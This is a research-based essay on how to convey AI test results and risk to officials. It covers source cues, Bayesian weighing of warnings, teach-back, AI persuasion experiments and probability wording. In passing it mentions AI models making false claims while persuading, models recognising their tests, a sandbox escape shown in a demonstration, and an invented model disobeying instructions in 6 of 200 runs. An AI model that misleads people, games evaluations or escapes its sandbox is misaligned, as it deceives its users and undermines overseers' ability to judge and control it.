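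A speaker's language style seems to affect attitudes towards their recommendation mainly when people hear it. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* (Sparks, Areni and Cox, 1998) compared powerful language with "powerless" language, which has features such as hedges and hesitations. Style affected ratings of the speaker in much the same way in text, audio and video, but its effect on attitudes towards the speaker's recommendation depended on the channel. Readers based those attitudes on the arguments, while audio and video appeared to encourage people to rely on their impression of the speaker.

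Relying on the speaker could penalise experts who are honest about doubt. In a 2024 replication, Løhre and colleagues found that experts were slightly more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.52). They found no support for the suggestion in Karmarkar and Tormala's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* that experts persuade more when they express uncertainty. Intonation can have a similar effect. Vaughan-Johnston (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, found that a falling pitch makes a speaker sound confident and, under some conditions, more persuasive. An expert who accurately tells a committee that the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6% may be less persuasive than one who says only "3%".

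People who care about the subject may be less distracted by a speaker's visibility. Two experiments in *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience* (1983) varied which participant in a discussion was visually prominent. Highly involved students processed the arguments more systematically regardless of who stood out, while less involved students made quicker, "top of the head" judgements. Many decision-makers are probably highly involved when AI is their main responsibility and much less so when it is one of many agenda items.

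### How much difference video makes

The older experiments used few speakers and few messages. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 7,609 Americans on 72 clips from political advertisements and popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, participants watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or received nothing, then rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim. Those who had watched or read the message also rated whether the events in it had really happened.

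Video changed attitudes more than text by only 0.08 standard deviations for the political advertisements and 0.11 for the Covid clips. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average viewer agreed more than about 53% or 54% of readers did. The difference was larger, at 0.26 and 0.28, for believing that the events had taken place, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had really called for free public college. Someone could be certain that Sanders said this and still think he was wrong.

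A small average effect could hide large opposite effects if video helped popular speakers and hurt unpopular ones. Wittenberg and colleagues did not vary how much people liked the speaker, so they could not test this directly. But the effects were fairly stable across the 72 messages and across groups of respondents, including supporters of different parties, which makes large opposite effects less likely. However, their method pulled the estimates for individual messages towards the average, so some variation between messages may have been lost. A polished advertisement is also quite different from an expert talking to eight legislators for an hour.

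Other studies have found a bigger role for the person on the screen. *More than scientists*, a study of climate change videos, found that the messenger's characteristics explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt from one video to the next. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. A supplementary set of message features, such as length and sentence length, explained 3%. Sentence length is a poor measure of how good an argument is, so these figures don't show that the messenger mattered seven times as much as the content.

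Video may also change which information viewers use, even when it has little effect on their final opinion. In Druckman's experiment, as described in *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?*, people who watched the Kennedy–Nixon debate on television relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who heard it on the radio. Most research on visible speakers measures attitudes or evaluations of this kind, so it cannot show whether people understood the content better or worse.

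### Source cues in writing

Documents leave out the speaker's face and voice but usually keep the name, job title and logo. Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013), in *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, tested whether the job title makes a difference, using a five-page summary of research on whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition. The researchers emailed 75,000 people on development agencies' mailing lists, and 807 took part (Evans, 2015, *Do policy briefs change beliefs?*). One group received the brief alone. Two more received it with an opinion piece, which the researchers credited to the director of a development organisation for one group and to a research fellow for the other. A fourth group received a brief on an unrelated topic.

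The brief made people more likely to have an opinion about the strength of the evidence, but this effect did not differ significantly between its three versions. The director's name had no detectable advantage over the research fellow's. This is only weak evidence that authority doesn't matter, because about half the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up and about 70% by the last. If the groups were equal in size, roughly 100 people in each answered the first follow-up, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Participants may also have regarded a research fellow as an authority.

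A choice experiment with policy professionals found more reliance on expert advice. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, surveyed 172 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. About half were government officials from low- and middle-income countries, and the rest worked for international organisations or aid agencies. Respondents repeatedly chose between two hypothetical programmes for raising school enrolment. The programmes differed in their estimated effect, how precise that estimate was, the research method, where the study took place and whether a local expert recommended the programme.

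The officials' choices implied that they would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if the expert recommended the programme. The median effect of 36 cash-transfer programmes on enrolment was 5.1 points, so the recommendation mattered about as much to them as the entire effect of a typical programme. The estimate is imprecise. It was significant only at the 10% level, with a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 11. For the staff of international organisations and aid agencies, the figure was 2.9 points. In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues put the officials' figure at 5.0.

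The officials knew only that this expert was local. They had no name, reasons or record of past advice, so the recommendation was close to a pure source cue. Relying on it could still be sensible, because a local expert may know things that an evaluation leaves out, such as whether the roads to the schools are passable in the rainy season. The officials also placed a value of 6.4 points on a study from their own country, which suggests they worried whether results from elsewhere would apply.

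Telling people who wrote a message does not always change how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told a third of participants that an expert AI model had written it, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). Ratings of the message's accuracy did not differ significantly either.

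Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief cannot explain the result. A better explanation may be that both labels indicated expertise, and that people had little reason to distrust either author on unfamiliar and fairly uncontroversial policies. Naming an AI company as the author of a report on its own model would be a much harder test. Because every condition used the same text, the experiment could not show whether participants would have noticed bad arguments.

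People with specialist training can still be swayed by who makes a claim. In *Who Said or What Said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) found clear evidence of authority bias and ideological bias among economists judging economic views. A technical adviser could therefore be better than a minister at checking a claim and still be influenced by the name attached to it.

### When relying on the source is reasonable

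Legislators routinely take cues from colleagues they trust. Relying on a source is reasonable when checking the claim would take more time or effort than it is worth, or when the decision-maker could not check it competently, as long as the cue gives some indication of whether the claim is right.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a source's warning should change someone's mind. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is real. The source warns about 80% of such risks when they are real and 20% when they are not. In 1,000 cases, 200 of the risks would be real and the source would warn about 160 of them. It would also warn about 160 of the 800 that were not real. Half of the 320 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

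If the source gave false alarms 60% of the time, it would still catch the same 160 real risks, but it would also give 480 false warnings. Only 25% of its warnings would be correct, so they should barely change anyone's estimate.

| Invented source | Warns when the risk is real | Warns when it is not | Chance of a real risk after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
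| Many false alarms | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Rarely warns | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

The third source misses most real risks, but its warnings are the most informative because it so rarely gives false ones. When it gives no warning, the estimate only falls from 20% to 16%. A decision-maker who simply labelled this source trustworthy or untrustworthy would misjudge either its warnings or the absence of one.

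Developers might resemble the third source. They know their own models best, but they may stay quiet about real problems because a warning could cost them sales or lead to regulation. A warning about a powerful model can also advertise it, or build support for rules that hurt smaller rivals more, and either benefit would encourage false alarms. The stronger pressure probably varies between companies, and comparing a company's past statements with what happened after release could show which one it is.

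Departing employees have often seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and some give up money to speak. But the public hears mainly from those who are worried. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, each of whom has a 0.1% chance of leaving with a public warning even if the risk is not real. There is then a 63% chance that at least one does so. If each person's chance rises to 0.5% when the risk is real, at least one warning is almost certain. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is real should therefore raise that estimate to about 28% on hearing only that somebody has left with a public warning. Jacob Coxon's testimony in New York would deserve more weight than that if it included specific claims that others could check, or if colleagues with separate evidence had reached the same conclusion.

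Advocates often have a known position. Whatever the tests of a new model showed, a group that campaigns against AI development would probably warn about it and an industry association would probably offer reassurance, so a decision-maker learns little from either statement alone. The evidence advocates bring, such as a leaked test result or a flaw they have found in the other side's calculation, may be far more useful. Unexpected statements are also informative, for example when a campaigner concedes that a safeguard works.

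Independent testers do not sell models of their own, but some depend on developers for access or income. When testers find no problems, they can make that result more reassuring by publishing what access they had and how often their earlier findings proved correct.

Agreement between sources is most informative when each has separate evidence. If two sources of the first kind in the table warn independently, the estimate rises from 20% to 50% after the first warning and to 80% after the second. If the second source has only read the first one's report, the estimate should stay at 50%. Two independent warnings from sources with many false alarms would raise it from 20% to only 31%, so one careful source can be more informative than several that often raise false alarms.

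Nobody has measured these rates for warnings about catastrophic AI risk, and there are few past cases to measure them on. A decision-maker can still ask any of these sources which earlier models they warned about, which they judged safe, and what happened next.

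## What questions and dialogue add

A decision-maker who asks an expert about past warnings learns something about the expert. Questions also let the expert correct misunderstandings, so dialogue should improve comprehension. Medical trials suggest that it often does. However, the largest recent experiments on conversation measured whether people changed their minds, so they provide little evidence about comprehension.

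### How grounding works

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that to tell someone something, a speaker has to say it, and then both people have to establish that the listener has understood it well enough for their purposes. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how they do this. The speaker presents a statement, and the listener responds with some evidence of having understood it. If the evidence points to a misunderstanding, they clear it up before moving on.

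Their main example is a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. He stumbles just before the last word, so she asks, "have a car?" She answers no only after he confirms that she heard correctly. Although he had already said the words of the question, he had not managed to ask it until then.

The same steps apply to the invented result of 6 failures in 200 runs. Suppose an expert gives a minister the failure rate and its 95% interval, and the minister replies, "So you're 95% sure it's safe?" The expert then knows that the minister has misunderstood the 95% and can explain what it refers to. If the minister later says that a rival model with 10 failures might be no worse, the expert has good evidence that the minister understood the explanation.

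A nod would have been much weaker evidence that the minister understood. Clark and Brennan describe nods and murmurs of "uh huh" as signs that listeners are passing up a chance to ask for clarification, which implies that they think they have understood. The minister could have nodded while believing that the model was 95% safe. A relevant reply is better evidence because its content can reveal a misunderstanding.

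Grounding can also succeed when both people are mistaken, because it requires only that they both believe the listener has understood to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". If the minister says "so the risk is low" and the expert agrees, each may have a different number in mind. Their purposes may differ too. A minister who needs one sentence for an interview will be satisfied sooner than one who has to draft a testing rule. People also try to limit the combined effort a conversation takes, so they may let a small misunderstanding pass.

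### Taking part and listening in

Many people encounter expert testimony by watching someone else ask the questions. In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only overheard it, using a game in which one person describes abstract figures so that a partner can identify them. Catchpole (2006) recounts in *Interaction in dialogue* that partners did better than overhearers, although both had heard the same descriptions.

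Schober and Clark attributed the partners' advantage over overhearers to being able to work with the speaker, confirm that they had understood, and settle on a way of seeing each figure that suited them both. Lack of time did not seem to explain the difference. A speaker moves on when the partner has found the right figure, even if an overhearer is still looking, but letting some overhearers stop and start the tape as often as they liked did not seem to help.

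Someone watching a hearing is in the overhearer's position. If a committee member with a computing background asks a witness about sandbox tests, the witness will stop explaining when that member is satisfied. A viewer who thinks a sandbox is a kind of software filter won't be corrected, even if they can pause the recording. Board members who attend a briefing but never speak may be only slightly better off, since the expert can at least see whether they look puzzled.

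Watching a dialogue may still be better than watching a lecture. Fox Tree (1999) found that overhearers identified figures more accurately when they heard two people discussing them than when they heard one person giving instructions. Catchpole replicated the result and suggests several explanations. For example, the partner may ask for a clarification that the overhearer also needs, or offer a second description that makes more sense than the speaker's. Viewers of a hearing might therefore learn more from well-informed questioning than from the witness's opening statement.

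An earlier experiment by Kraut and colleagues (1982) supports the same conclusion but has a flaw. People who overheard someone describing a film retold the plot better when the speaker had received more feedback. In the condition without feedback, the experimenters had muted the speaker's partner without telling either person. Catchpole points out that the speaker may have misinterpreted the silence. The result may therefore not fully apply to an expert addressing officials on a video call with their microphones and cameras off, because the expert knows why nobody is responding.

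People can understand much of a conversation from its transcript. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues gave 60 people transcripts of matching games that others had played by text chat. These readers picked the right figure out of 12 in 62% of cases, compared with about 8% for guessing. In a second experiment, descriptions from the last round of a game were somewhat harder for outsiders to understand than those from the first, probably because the players had developed their own shorthand. In a long hearing, speakers might similarly start to call a test result "the sandbox number", and someone who reads only the final exchanges may not know which test they mean.

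### Asking people to explain it back

Doctors have a practical reason to test comprehension, because patients must understand a treatment or study before they can give informed consent to it. In a method called teach-back, clinicians ask patients to explain in their own words what they have heard, which can reveal misunderstandings that clinicians would miss if they relied on a nod. They then correct any errors and ask again.

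*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent in randomised trials up to 2010. It counted only test scores, not how well people felt they understood. The pooled effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. The last column shows the median difference in average test score between the groups with and without the improvement, calculated from the individual results in the review.

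| Method | Attempts | Pooled effect | Share with a significant gain | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 31% | 4 |
| Improved consent form | 22 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 41% | 3 |
| Extended discussion | 6 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 50% | 10.5 |
| Test with feedback | 3 | Not pooled | 33% | 11 |

The pooled effects suggest that a better form helps about three times as much as a longer discussion, but the individual results do not support this. An effect of 1.73 would put the average reader of an improved form above about 96% of those who read the ordinary one. Yet in 15 of the 21 comparisons with reported scores, the improved form raised scores by six points or less, or lowered them. Nishimura and colleagues could pool only 22 of the 54 attempts, so a few unusually successful forms may have strongly influenced the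 estimate. The medians also have problems, because they combine different tests and give a trial of 20 people the same weight as one of 200.

The best evidence for discussion comes from a 1996 trial with 230 cancer patients. Those who also had a telephone conversation with an oncology nurse scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for the others. In a trial with 113 HIV patients, however, talking to the enrolling doctor raised scores only from 60% to 63%, which was not a significant difference. Both trials added the discussion to the usual procedure, so the patients who had it also spent more time on the material, and some of the benefit may come from hearing it twice.

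Only one of the three attempts at testing with feedback produced a significant gain. Elderly volunteers who had to retake a quiz up to three times if they got any answer wrong scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others, though practice with the quiz questions could explain part of the difference. In the other two attempts, staff asked patients with mental illness scripted questions and gave them the correct answers. Scores rose by about 10 points, but with only 24 and 32 people, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

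More recent reviews favour teach-back, but they don't provide a single reliable estimate of its effect. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work best for surgical consent. *Teach-back*, a 2020 systematic review, reports that the method was effective in 95% of studies. Most of these tested learning immediately afterwards, and a count of positive studies does not show how much people learned. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found frequent benefits, but no two trials of the same outcome were similar enough to combine.

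Some gains do last. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes one study of heart failure patients whose knowledge had improved seven days after a nurse-led teach-back programme and was still higher at 90 days. A gain that lasted as long among decision-makers would cover the time between a briefing and many votes.

Asking people whether they have understood is a poor substitute for checking that they have. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study in Romania, found that how well people thought they understood a consent procedure didn't match how well they did on a test. Clinicians still tend not to check. In a 2021 survey of doctors training in internal medicine, cited in the surgical review, only 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

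An expert could use teach-back in an AI briefing by asking, "If a colleague asks you tomorrow what the 3% means, what will you tell them?" The official should answer in their own words, because repeating "6 in 200" doesn't show that they understand it. However, patients usually have a personal stake in understanding what they are told, whereas a minister may be content to leave the details to an adviser.

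### Conversations that persuade

Researchers can now study dialogue on a very large scale by having people talk with AI systems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model.

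Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's attitudes 2.94 points more than its static message did, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a message shifted attitudes by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to reply. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so participants who talked to the AI also received much more material. The amount of material seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify, and found that each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than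 telling it to use stories or moral appeals.

Many of those factual claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated would persuade people most, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less accurate.

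The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

AI models can also be more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed British policy questions with an AI model or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI still shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

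The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). An expert speaking at 150 words a minute could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, so the gap might be much smaller in a spoken briefing.

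Both studies measured agreement with a policy, which has no right answer, so they tested persuasion rather than comprehension. Even the effect of extra facts is ambiguous. Participants may have weighed each fact, or they may have relied on heuristic processing and taken a long list of facts as a sign that the AI knew the subject.

### Conversations that inform

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californian voters before the November 2024 election to test their knowledge. They assigned each voter to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult the official voter guide on a web page. The others could question a chatbot, also called BallotBot, that drew its answers from the same guide. Everyone then took a five-question multiple-choice quiz with their source still open.

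The chatbot made no difference on basic questions, whose answers appeared in the first page or two of the guide. On questions about material later in the guide, its users scored 13.7 percentage points higher, cutting the error rate from about 24% to 11%. They were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer, and took seven seconds less per question.

Much of this advantage may come from finding information faster rather than understanding it better. Ash and colleagues worded the answers so that people could not find them with a simple text search, which probably made the guide harder to use than the chatbot. A week later they gave a similar quiz without either source, and the two groups' average scores did not differ. The second quiz might have missed a small benefit, because it had only three questions and about a fifth of the participants had dropped out by then. Still,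 the result suggests that an adviser who questions a chatbot about a long system card could answer a minister's query well while the chatbot is open, but later remember no more than a colleague who searched the document.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), a Caltech-led study, compared a chatbot with a static article. Unlike the 2025 persuasion experiments, it kept the content of the two closely matched. American voters received material intended to prepare them for false claims about election fraud. Most discussed it with a chatbot that followed a script but could answer questions, and the rest read it as an article. They then read articles making the false claims and rated their agreement with those claims from 0 to 10.

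The material reduced agreement with the rumours by an average of 0.32 points compared with unrelated content. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, but this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent, because 4,808 people used the chatbot and only 624 read an article. Linegar and colleagues acknowledge that the design could detect only large differences.

Belief in a false rumour is a closer measure of comprehension than support for a policy, because the rumour has a correct answer. But people can reject a rumour without knowing why it is false. The material also reduced agreement with rumours it had not covered, so some participants may have become more sceptical about fraud claims in general. A similar test for AI risk would need to include true warnings as well as false ones, to check whether people had become better at telling them apart or only more suspicious.

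### Role-play and live demonstrations

In a role-play exercise, officials make decisions and deal with the consequences. In Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, participants play governments and AI companies. They choose policies and investments over several rounds as the technology advances, and facilitators decide the results. A player who skips safety tests to stay ahead of a rival may understand competitive pressure better than someone who has read a paragraph about it.

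The outcome of a game is not evidence of how likely that outcome is in reality. If the facilitators' rules make accidents common, players will see many accidents. They might learn how two pressures interact but still misjudge the probabilities. The designers' published lessons from Intelligence Rising rely on facilitators' observations of dozens of games, which show how people play but don't test what they understood. To test comprehension, researchers could ask players which events followed from the rules and which conclusions apply outside the game, then compare their answers with those of people who had spent the same time reading and discussing the scenario.

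Live demonstrations let officials see a capability for themselves. A presenter might clone a legislator's voice from a short recording, or have a model find and exploit a software flaw. A successful demonstration proves that something is possible under those conditions, but doesn't show how often it happens. A model that escapes from its sandbox on screen looks the same whether it does so in 3% of runs or 21%, and presenters naturally choose an example that works.

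Questions can make a demonstration more informative. Officials can ask how many attempts the presenter made beforehand, whether the safeguards were on, and what an ordinary user would need to do the same. They can also suggest their own input, which is harder to rehearse. Afterwards, the presenter could ask them to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. If most guess far too high, the demonstration was probably vivid but left them with a poor idea of the risk.

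### When questions do not help

An official who has never heard that models can recognise tests will not ask whether the model under discussion recognised its test. The researchers supplied the questions in the BallotBot quiz. When participants looked up answers to their own questions instead, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer but were no more likely to report finding an answer. A short list of questions, handed out before a briefing, would help officials know what to ask. It could cover what the test counted, what it left out and what result would have worried the developer.

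Questions also take time. If an hour-long briefing has 20 minutes for discussion and each exchange takes four minutes, the audience can ask five questions. Two on whether AI is conscious and one on a company's share price would leave eight minutes to discuss the test results. The person asking may learn what they wanted to know while everyone else misses the main finding. The expert can reduce this risk by presenting that finding first and checking that people have understood it before opening the discussion.

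Senior people may be reluctant to reveal that they are confused, especially in front of rivals, journalists or their own staff. A minister might nod at "saturated benchmark" without understanding it, and the expert may be too deferential to check. Private briefings should make it easier to admit confusion, as should letting officials send questions in writing or have an adviser ask for them. The wording of a teach-back question also matters, because "Can you repeat that?" sounds like an exam. Asking what the minister will tell colleagues presents the answer as preparation for the job.

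The person answering may also adjust to what the listener wants to hear. This can happen with an AI too. In their 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would shift a participant's opinion most, then had the AI send that reply. In open-source models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

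Human experts get similar signals from an audience. An expert who sees a chairman frown at "we don't know" may give a firmer estimate the next time the subject comes up, particularly if they hope to be invited back. Staff could check for this by sending the expert a few important questions before the meeting and comparing the written answers with the spoken ones. If a written range of 1% to 6% has become "about 3%" by the end of the meeting, someone should ask why the expert dropped the range.

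## Words, numbers and graphics for probability and uncertainty

"About 3%" and "between 1% and 6%" can both be honest reports of the same test, but an official who hears only the first will probably think the result is more precise than it is. The choice between words, numbers and pictures also affects how people understand a result. Words leave the most room for different conclusions, and experts who want to persuade seem to take advantage of this.

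### Five versions of 6 in 200

In an invented example, a model disobeyed its instructions in 6 of 200 test runs. A briefing paper could present this result in words, numbers or graphics.

| Format | Wording or display | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "The model is very unlikely to disobey its instructions" | Whether the writer is worried | The rate, and that it comes from a test |
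| Percentage | "The model disobeyed in 3% of test runs" | How the rate compares with another model's | How few runs there were |
| Frequency | "The model disobeyed in 6 of 200 test runs" | What the developer counted, and in how many runs | How the rate compares with 9 in 350 |
| Range | "A true rate of 1% to 6% would fit the test results" | That another 200 runs might give a different count | That the range covers only the luck of the sample |
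| Icons | 200 small squares, 6 of them red | How small the share is | How serious each failure was, and that the count could have come out differently |

Nine failures in 350 test runs may look worse than six in 200 until someone works out that the rates are 2.6% and 3%. Percentages make that comparison easy, but they don't show the number of runs. One sentence can combine a count, a percentage and a range: "The model disobeyed in 6 of 200 test runs (3%; a true rate of 1% to 6% would fit this result)."

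A writer can also make the result look better or worse without changing the format. "The model obeyed in 97% of runs" probably sounds safer than "it disobeyed in 3%". If a rival model disobeyed in 10 of 200 runs (5%), its rate would be 2 percentage points higher, or 67% higher. Both figures are correct, but "67% higher" doesn't show how low the two rates are.

### How people read "very unlikely"

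Much of the research on verbal probabilities uses reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, "unlikely" for those below 33%, "likely" for those above 66% and "very likely" for those above 90%. On that scale, the model in the example is "very unlikely" to disobey in any one run.

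Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability phrases as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase.

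Among participants who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%. A reader with that interpretation would expect about 66 failures in 200 runs, not 6. Participants also read high-probability phrases as closer to 50%, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Several sentences contained confusing double negatives, but readings did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase.

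The median reading of "unlikely" was also 33%, so as a group these participants hardly distinguished it from "very unlikely". Readers may likewise miss the distinction in Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk as "low rather than very low", which is informative only if they can tell the two phrases apart. However, the experiment did not test "low" and "very low", and people may not read them the way they read "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

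Printing the range in the sentence lowered the median reading of "very unlikely" to 17% and the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. But 17% is still too high, even though these participants could see that the term meant less than 10%. Some may have given their own view of the climate instead of the one expressed in the sentence.

The clickable table helped less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could mean. Only 14% of these ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions when the table was available, compared with 6% when it wasn't. If a safety report defined "low" in an appendix, most readers would probably guess at its meaning in the same way.

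*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that found the same pattern well beyond Illinois, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, members of the public read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than intended. Putting numbers beside the words raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most readings were still wrong, but the numbers also made them more similar across languages.

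### Fixed scales in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies, whose readers are officials, have a similar problem. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, proposed giving each phrase a fixed numerical meaning. American and British agencies later adopted scales of this kind. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the two scales and found that they defined every phrase differently. Under these scales and the IPCC's, the same probability can have three different descriptions.

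| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Remote | Remote or highly unlikely |
| 12% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | No phrase |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 82% | Likely | Very likely | Highly probable or very likely |

The phrases "realistic possibility" and "unlikely" can both mean a 30% chance. A minister may well want to act on a report that calls losing control of an AI system a "realistic possibility", but might set aside one that calls it "unlikely".

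Intelligence analysts do not always use probability phrases as official scales define them. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian and 27 British analysts how well different probabilities matched each phrase. On average, the best match for "remote chance" was 23% for the Canadians and 17% for the British, while the official scales put it at no more than 5% or 10%. A few very high answers probably raised these averages, and the analysts could answer only in steps of 10%, so the typical analyst may have been closer to the official meaning. For most phrases, the British analysts' answers fitted the American scale better than the British one.

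One remedy is to base the scale on how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues built a scale from the Canadian analysts' answers and tested it on the British analysts' answers. On average, 79% of the British answers fell within its ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British scale. They also built a scale for climate reports from American readers' answers, and it did better than the IPCC's scale with British and Australian readers.

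However, ordinary usage can be a poor guide to what a word should mean. In one version of the new climate scale, "likely" covered 40% to 75%, so an author could call an event likely even if it probably would not happen. Writing "likely (60% to 70%)" avoids this problem, and Ho and colleagues also recommend combining phrases with numbers.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test critics' concern that precise figures in intelligence reports make officials too confident. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those given words. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate. Numbers may therefore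 be safer for officials who read estimates than for experts who produce them. The experiments did not measure whether numbers improved understanding of the reports.

### Why experts choose words when they want to persuade

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) tests whether experts take advantage of vague language. In the experiment, 145 academic social scientists described the results of real policy studies to 66 policymakers, mostly civil servants in central government, from five countries. Each result was a change in percentage points, such as the increase in health insurance take-up after people received a letter. The social scientists wrote a number, picked a word such as "tiny" or "substantial" from a list, and then chose which they would rather send.

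*Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Policymakers Lab's short summary of a study, reports that researchers chose words over numbers 41% of the time when they were trying to persuade a policymaker, compared with 12.5% when they were aiming for accuracy. Researchers in the accuracy group could earn a bonus if the policymaker guessed the true effect, while those in the persuasion group were more likely to earn one if the policymaker's guess was high.

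The persuaders also chose stronger words. Thaler and colleagues asked other researchers what size of effect each one suggested. By this measure, the persuaders' words implied effects 49% larger than the words of the researchers who were aiming for accuracy. The persuaders' numbers were only 13% larger. The 49% compares the two groups' choice of words, though someone who read only the lab's summary could easily think it compares words with numbers.

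This is probably because people dislike lying outright. A researcher who knows that a policy raised take-up by 4 points would have to lie to write "6 points", but could defend "substantial" if anyone complained. Persuaders mostly moved from words such as "small" and "modest" to words such as "considerable", and few went as far as "enormous". Similarly, if a model disobeyed 6 times in 200, a company could say that it "rarely" disobeys and a campaigner could say that it does so "repeatedly", without either misstating the count.

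A second experiment, with 1,000 Americans recruited online, supports this explanation. Half of them knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to the other half, who had to guess it. People slanted their words but gave an honest number in 28% of responses, and did the reverse in only 2%.

People can also use ranges to slant an estimate without lying. In a version of the experiment where people chose between an exact number and a range 10 points wide, those who wanted to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. If the true chance was 57%, for example, they could say "between 55% and 65%". A range in a safety report is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from a standard method chosen before the results were known.

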